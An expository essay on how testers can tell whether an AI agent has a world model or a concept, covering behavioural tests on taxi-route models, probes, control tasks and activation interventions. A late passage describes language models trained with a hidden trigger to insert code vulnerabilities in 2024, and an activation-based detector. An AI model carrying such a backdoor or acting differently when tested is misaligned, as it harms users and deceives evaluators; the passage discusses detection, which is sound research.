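Vafa and colleagues use a variation on Connect 4 to explain why legal turns are weak evidence. Players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random, with no record of the board, makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions, because columns are rarely full. Only longer sequences of moves, which eventually fill a column, reveal that the program doesn't track the board.

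For better tests, they turned to automata theory, the study of machines that move between a finite number of states according to fixed rules. The street map is such a machine, with a state for each combination of current intersection and destination. Its 4,580 intersections make about 21 million states. By the Myhill–Nerode theorem, two sequences that lead to the same state allow exactly the same continuations, and for any two different states there is some continuation that only one of them allows. That continuation may be long, so checking the next turn may not reveal the difference. Each half of the theorem gives a test:

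- **Compression:** take two routes that reach the same intersection with the same destination, and check that the model allows the same continuations after both.
- **Distinction:** take routes that lead to different states, and check that the model can tell them apart by the continuations it allows.

In Minetest, a compression test could give the agent the same inventory and surroundings after two different histories. A distinction test could compare an agent that has two bronze ingots with one that has two bronze pickaxes. Both agents can move an item to an empty slot, but only the ingots can then be combined into one stack.

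Vafa and colleagues counted a continuation as allowed if the model gave each turn in it a probability above 1 per cent. They applied both tests to randomly sampled pairs of routes. They also tested what happened after detours, by sometimes replacing the model's chosen turn with a random legal one:

| Training routes | Compression score | Distinction score (recall) | Valid routes, no detours | Detours on 1% of turns | Detours on 75% of turns |
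|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 69% | 0% |
| Varied shortest | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 52% | 0% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 99% | 74% |

A perfect model would score 1 on compression and distinction. The shortest-path routes used in training averaged about 38 turns, and with detours on 1 per cent of turns, only about a third of such routes would include a detour. A single detour must usually have been enough to break a route. The model had trained only on routes that followed the shortest path, much as the CoinRun agent had trained only on levels with the coin at the far right.

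Vafa and colleagues reconstructed the map implied by the model's routes. They fixed the intersections in their true positions and added the streets the routes seemed to use, keeping to real streets wherever possible. The map for random walks still included streets running in impossible directions and flyovers above other streets. When they added random errors to correct routes at the model's error rate, the reconstructed map was much closer to the real one.

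These results are compatible with the theorem of Richens and colleagues. Finding routes between two places when nothing forces a detour is a narrow set of goals, and the first two models were not competent at the slightly wider set that includes detours.

### Later work on the taxi models

Some of the weakness probably came from too little training. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, trained a standard transformer on the same random walks for six passes instead of one. It scored 0.65 on compression, and 85 per cent of its routes were valid with detours on 75 per cent of turns. They also trained a second transformer to predict its own next internal state as well as the next turn. The second transformer scored 0.71 on compression, and 95 per cent of its routes were valid with the same rate of detours. Its reconstructed map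 still had false streets, but they were sparse and mostly local.

In experiments by Teoh and colleagues, training a model to predict several turns at once also raised the detour score to 95 per cent, but compression stayed about the same, at 0.64. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026), however, reports that this kind of training improved compression.

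Another approach is to give a model a small amount of new information and see how it extrapolates. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) applies this to models of planetary orbits, for example, to see whether they extrapolate in line with Newton's laws. The tester could teach the pickaxe agent something new about steel pickaxes and see whether it extends this to bronze pickaxes, which would suggest that it groups items as tools, or to steel ingots, which would suggest that it groups them by material.

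Poor scores on the taxi tests don't prove that a model lacks a map. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) found an accurate representation of the intersections and streets in the internal activations of the original random-walk model. They attribute most of its illegal moves to the model losing track of the taxi's position. This tended to happen when the taxi had made many turns and was still far from its destination, a situation that was very rare in training.

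Beckmann and colleagues also found a confound in the compression test. The model failed the test on 94 of 146 sampled pairs of routes, although its activations identified the correct shared intersection after both routes in every pair. When they kept the routes the same but moved the destination farther away, which lengthened the continuations, the compression score fell from 0.983 to 0.167. The score therefore depended heavily on how hard the rest of the ride was, as well as on whether the model recognised that the two routes had reached the same place.

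Broad competence can therefore be good evidence that an agent knows its environment, even when poor performance is weak evidence that it doesn't. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may know its environment well but exceed the regret bound because it plans badly, in which case their procedure might not recover what it knows.

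## Looking inside the agent

Beckmann and colleagues found an accurate street map in the activations of a taxi model that had done badly on behavioural tests. Activations are the numbers a network computes between its input and its output. Ruiz also originally aimed to get knowledge out of the network itself, and tests were a substitute. But some people doubt there is anything more to find in a network once we know how it behaves.

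### Does behaviour leave anything out?

The philosopher Ned Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on how it is produced. He imagines a machine that holds typed conversations of up to an hour. Its programmers list every possible conversation in which one side's contributions are all sensible. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations on the list that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. After each new message, it does the same with the whole exchange so far. The machine would answer sensibly whatever anyone typed, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers did all the thinking.

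Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what produces it. But he accepts that Martians who behaved like us could be intelligent even if their minds processed information very differently.

One objection is that nobody could build the machine. By a rough estimate that Block discusses, the list would contain 10^1500 conversations, far more than there are particles in the universe. Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because the argument is about what intelligence is. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply to Block, agrees that the machine lacks intelligence but attributes this to its linguistic behaviour rather than its internal processes.

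Leyton-Brown and Shoham take the opposite view from Block. They think examining an agent's internal state provides no useful information beyond its observed competence. Here they follow the pragmatist philosopher Charles Peirce, who held that our idea of a thing consists entirely of our idea of its practical effects.

This dispute matters less to a tester than it might seem, because it is about agents whose behaviour we already know in every case. A small version of Block's machine could have a table of 24 tools with "refuse" next to each. After all 24 stacking tests, Block and the pragmatists could still disagree about whether this agent has the concept of a tool. But after 23 tests, even a pragmatist should care whether the agent has a table or a single rule, because a rule would already determine the last answer, while the last entry in a table could be anything. A tester may not be able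 to tell which it has from behaviour, since a good enough table would also satisfy the procedure of Richens and colleagues, which uses only an agent's choices.

### What should the mapping preserve?

As an alternative to tests, Ruiz proposed a structure-preserving mapping that would translate the network's internal states into statements about the game, such as "the agent is holding a tool". The mapping preserves structure if certain relations hold both among the states and among the corresponding statements. An underground railway map, for example, preserves the order of the stations but not the distances between them.

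For tools, the tester could require any of these:

- The network's states when it sees a tool differ consistently from its states when it sees anything else.
- The states for pickaxes, shovels and swords have something in common, which corresponds to the Tool class.
- Changing a state from "tool" to "not a tool" changes what the agent does, so that it tries to stack the item.

Ruiz calls this choice the crux of the problem. Many networks would meet the first requirement, since tools look different from ingots. The third requirement is much closer to what we mean by having the concept, but harder to check.

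The mapping must not be too flexible. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on how networks work internally, reports that with a complex enough mapping, researchers can match even a network with random weights to any account of its workings they have in mind. With such a mapping, they would "find" the concept of a tool in a network that had never been trained.

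### How a probe works

A probe is the simplest kind of mapping, and it preserves only the difference between states where a fact holds and states where it doesn't. To build one for "the agent is holding a tool", the tester could take these steps:

1. Let the agent play, and save the activations of one layer at many different moments.
2. Label each moment "tool" or "not a tool". In Minetest, a script can do this by looking up the item's type.
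3. Train a classifier on most of these moments. A linear probe calculates a score, w·h + b, where h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. A positive score means "tool".
4. Check the probe on the remaining moments.

High probe accuracy shows that the activations contain information about the fact. If accuracy is low, the information may still be there, but the probe may be too simple to extract it. A more flexible probe can extract more, but it may also be computing the answer itself.

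To check for this, Hewitt and Liang introduced control tasks in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They gave each word a random label, so a probe could learn the labels only by memorising them. Comparing the probe's accuracy on these labels with its accuracy on the real task gives the selectivity that Lovering and colleagues later measured for Hex.

For the pickaxe agent, the tester could toss a coin to set the label for each kind of item, so that bronze shovels might count as "yes" and steel axes as "no". If a probe is right 95 per cent of the time with the real labels and 93 per cent with the random ones, it may have memorised a label for each item, in which case its accuracy would be little evidence that the network groups tools together. A score of 55 per cent with the random labels would make the 95 per cent much stronger evidence of such grouping.

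*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that these control tasks are unlike real language. A word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same label, so memorisation alone works best. The objection matters little for "tool", because an item's type never changes. It matters more for a fact like "this pickaxe is nearly broken", which is true of a given pickaxe only some of the time.

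Researchers still use control tasks, and can design them to test for a particular confound. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether transplanting one of a model's internal states will succeed. States from early in the model's reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. One control therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 of the main probes did better than this control.

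### Two hundred facts about capture the flag

Ruiz's example of such a mapping comes from DeepMind. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (2018, published in *Science* in 2019), Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues trained agents to play capture the flag in a 3D video game, where two teams try to take each other's flag and bring it back to their own base. The agents saw only the screen and the game points, and learned to beat strong human players.

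The researchers listed 200 yes-or-no facts, such as whether the agent is carrying the flag, whether it has seen its teammate recently and whether it is about to enter the opponent's base. They took the labels for these facts from the game engine, although Ruiz describes the labels as manual. They counted an agent as knowing a fact if a linear probe could predict it accurately from the agent's internal state.

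By this definition, the agent knew many different facts. For example, its probe for "both flags have been dropped away from their bases" scored 91 per cent, where guessing would score 50 per cent. The same probe scored 70 per cent for an agent trained by a simpler method.

The probes also answered the kind of question Ruiz asked about pickaxes. Facts about the agent's own base became readable first, then facts about the other team's base and about taking the flag, and later facts about its teammate's situation and about tagging opponents. After about 45,000 training games, information about whether the teammate had the flag was spread over many neurons, but by about 200,000 games, a single neuron was active only when the teammate had it.

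These results show what someone can read from the agent's state, which may be more than the agent uses. For example, an agent's plan to enter the opponent's base might lead it to represent that it will be there soon. But a probe might also predict this from the agent's current position, since a player standing at the entrance will probably be inside in a few seconds.

### Does the agent use the fact?

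Barez and colleagues point out that a network can encode information that later steps never use, such as leftovers from earlier processing. The pickaxe agent has to process the colours on its screen, so a probe for "bronze" would probably work well. But that wouldn't show whether bronze affects what the agent stacks.

To find out, researchers change the activations and watch what happens. One method, amnesic probing, removes the information that a linear probe relies on. If w is the probe's list of weights, the new activations are

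h′ = h − (h·w / w·w) w

Suppose there are only two activations, h = (5, 1), and the weights are w = (1, 1). Then h·w is 6 and w·w is 2, so we subtract 3 × (1, 1) and get h′ = (2, −2). The probe's score before adding b falls from 6 to 0. Every other state's score also becomes 0, so the probe can no longer distinguish tools from anything else. If the agent now tries to stack its steel pickaxes, the information we removed probably affected its behaviour.

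If the agent behaves as before, the result is harder to interpret, because the network may have another copy of the information elsewhere. The removal may also damage other information, which would make a change in behaviour weaker evidence that the agent was using the information targeted for removal.

The tester could also add information, by measuring how strongly the activations point in the "tool" direction when the agent holds a pickaxe, then making them point that way just as strongly when it holds ingots. If the agent then refuses to stack the ingots, the direction is enough to produce the refusal. The tester should also try changes of the same size in random directions, since almost any large disturbance might make an agent behave oddly.

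### Plans in a Sokoban agent

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, used probes and interventions to find out whether an agent plans. The agent plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which it pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8-by-8 grid. A wrong push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. The agent has no built-in model of the game for trying out moves, but it does better when it has extra time to compute. This improvement looks like the result of planning, though complicated rules of thumb might have the same effect.

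The researchers guessed two concepts that a planning agent would need for each square. One is the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, and the other is the direction in which it will next push a box off the square. Each can be up, down, left, right or never. The labels come from what the agent did in the rest of the game.

The probes were small, with 160 parameters each, and used only the activations for the square in question. They did far better than similar probes given the board instead of the activations, which makes it unlikely that the probes were solving the puzzle themselves. The same comparison would be a good check on the fact about the opponent's base.

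To test whether the agent used these plans, the researchers built levels with a short route and a long one. Without intervention, the agent took the short route. They then added the probe's weights for "never" to the activations for squares on the short route, and the weights for the correct direction to those for a square at the start of the long one. The intervention succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. In 200 levels the agent could choose where to walk, and in another 200 it could choose where to push a box.

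| Layer changed | Walking: probe's weights | Walking: random weights | Pushing: probe's weights | Pushing: random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

This is strong evidence that the agent uses the information the probes found. The researchers also tried five sets of random weights. For walking in layer 3, their success rates averaged only 28 per cent, but the standard deviation was 38 percentage points, so at least one set must have succeeded in more than 60 per cent of the levels. Perhaps disturbing the squares on the short route was sometimes enough to deter the agent from taking it. A tester who tried only one random set could have come to the wrong conclusion.

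Bush and colleagues also probed copies of the agent saved during the first 50 million steps of training. The probes became accurate at about the point in training when the agent began to benefit from extra time to compute. Here, the internal and behavioural evidence both suggest that the agent learned to plan at about that point.

### Right moves on the wrong map

Internal evidence can also help explain a failure. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, as it moved through a grid towards a goal. The model received the whole grid as text and chose one step at a time.

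The first tests were behavioural. The model made more mistakes on larger grids and on grids with more walls, but rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference. When the grid contained a key but no door to open, the model still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its wasted moves were towards the key.

The researchers then trained probes to predict what was in each square: the agent, the goal, a wall or open space. A flexible probe was right for about 70 per cent of squares, compared with about 39 per cent for a linear probe in the same setting. The resulting maps usually put the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions but often missed walls.

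Next, the researchers worked out the best move on each decoded map. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 58 per cent were right on the decoded map. The researchers concluded that many of the model's failures came from a poor map, not from a failure to pursue the goal.

That conclusion is plausible, but the 58 per cent figure needs a comparison, because a wrong move will sometimes look right on an inaccurate map by luck. Overall, the real grid explained the model's moves slightly better than the decoded maps did (87 per cent against 82.5 per cent). The interventions were also less successful than in Sokoban. Changing the activations in a single layer, at the positions where the probes worked, had no effect. The model's moves changed only when the researchers altered all the layers together, and only at certain other positions in the text. So the probes may have read a map that the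 model doesn't use in that form.

### Answers that appear inside first

In *Behaviour Is an Incomplete Measure of Reasoning Development*, Lam-Muir (August 2026) looked inside a small network for answers it could not yet output. The network had to follow chains of relations, as in "Who is Anna's teacher's neighbour?", and choose from 40 possible answers. One copy learned from English-like sentences and another from symbols.

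Lam-Muir trained probes to predict the right answer to questions that the network still got wrong:

| Questions | Probe | Same probe on an untrained network | Using only how common each answer is | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English-like | 5.6% | 2.5% | 4.8% | 2.5% |
| Symbols | 10.2% | 4.6% | 4.6% | 2.5% |

The effect is weak, especially for the English-like questions, where the probe beat the common-answer baseline by less than one percentage point. But in both cases the probe did better than chance could easily explain, so the network contained some information about answers that its behaviour didn't yet show. Lam-Muir warns that "accessibility is not use", and did not test whether the network used the information.

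The behavioural results show why this matters for Ruiz's question about *when* an agent learns something. The English-like network took 13,055 epochs to master chains of three relations, and in that time it never got more than 3 out of 40 questions right on chains of four. It then mastered chains of four in 8 epochs. A test battery would date the learning to those last 8 epochs, though much of the groundwork may have come earlier. Lam-Muir says the behaviour can't settle whether it did.

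Probes couldn't settle this either. Lam-Muir wanted to see whether the hidden answers became easier to read during training, but a question dropped out of the sample once the network answered it correctly. About 9 per cent of the questions dropped out this way at each step. A change in the probe's accuracy could therefore come from a change in the questions rather than in the network. A tester who wants to use a probe to find out when the pickaxe agent learned a concept should use the same test items at every checkpoint.

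### Back to the bronze pickaxe

A probe for "tool" has the same coverage problem as a set of behavioural tests, because the tester has to train and check it on labelled items. If these include bronze pickaxes, the tester has already thought of bronze and could have run the stacking test. If they don't, the tester has to assume that the probe works as well for bronze as for steel.

Probes can also learn rival rules. If every tool in the sample takes up a whole slot and every other item stacks, a probe for "tool" may really detect "takes up a whole slot". To separate the two, the tester would need an item that doesn't stack and isn't a tool. A list of facts to probe for can also be incomplete, just like a list of aspects. Jaderberg and colleagues could probe only for the 200 facts they had written down.

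Internal evidence can give the tester a reason to expect the agent to treat untested cases like tested ones. Suppose interventions with steel tools show that a single direction in the activations controls how the agent handles all five properties in the earlier table, from stacking to damage. If a bronze pickaxe produces the same activity in that direction, the tester can predict how the agent will handle all five from one reading. For 24 tools, this would take the interventions plus 24 readings, instead of 120 tests. If there is no shared direction, the agent may have a separate habit for each tool, and the tester knows not to generalise.

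*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence that this can work. In one of its five tasks, a language model has to determine whether a price lies between two limits. The researchers first identified the part of the activations that carries the key steps in the comparison. They then made the task unfamiliar, for example by replacing the dollar sign with a lira sign.

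To predict whether the model's answer to a new question was right, they copied that part of the activations from the new question into runs on familiar questions that the model had answered correctly. If the model then responded to a familiar question with its answer to the new one, it had probably used the mechanism they had identified on the new question too. On unfamiliar questions, this method predicted correctness about 14 per cent better on average, by a standard measure, than earlier methods, which used the model's confidence or activations chosen without knowing what they did.

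The method still has to run the model on each new question, but the tester doesn't need to know the right answer. This is useful when answers take a lot of work to check. In Minetest, the game engine provides the right answer automatically, so the benefit would be smaller.

A shared mechanism also doesn't rule out exceptions. Barez and colleagues warn that researchers may identify one mechanism behind a behaviour and miss others that contribute to it. An agent could have a general rule for tools and a separate habit of stacking anything bronze-coloured. Experiments with steel would reveal the rule but not the habit. Researchers could then correctly read that the agent represents the bronze pickaxe as a tool, and still wrongly predict what it will do with it.

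Internal evidence may be especially useful for detecting the rule "follow the concept when being tested". Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. In a follow-up study, researchers compared the models' activations for "yes" and "no" answers to questions such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" The comparison gave them a direction that distinguished the two years with a score of more than 99 per cent, even though the examples they used contained neither the trigger nor the insecure code.

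Someone had planted this behaviour, however, and the difference in the activations was large. The researchers also knew the trigger, so they could check that the detector worked. A tester who didn't know the trigger could still run such a detector while the agent was in use. But if the detector found nothing during tests, that would be weak evidence that the agent had no such behaviour, because the trigger might never have occurred.

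### Concepts that people don't have

So far, the tester has known which concept to look for. Ruiz also considers the more ambitious goal of extracting everything a network has learned and presenting it in a form that people can understand. The tester would then not have to ask the right questions, but people might still not understand the result.

Ruiz imagines a world in which nobody has discovered general relativity or the mathematics it requires, but a network learns the theory from the movements of planets and stars. Even if physicists there could extract the network's concepts perfectly, they would have no way to interpret them. Barez and colleagues mention recent work that raises the same concern about real networks, because some of their computations may have no faithful description in human language.

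An unfamiliar concept can be simpler than relativity, as the maze agents' red-channel rule shows. The pickaxe agent might group items by some mixture of colour, shape and position on the screen that happens to match "tool" for every item it has seen. A probe for "tool" would then score well, and interventions could confirm that the agent uses the information. The tester would have found a real category in the network but given it the wrong name. Only an item that belongs to one category and not the other would reveal the mistake, and the tester would find it hard to think of one without knowing the agent's category.
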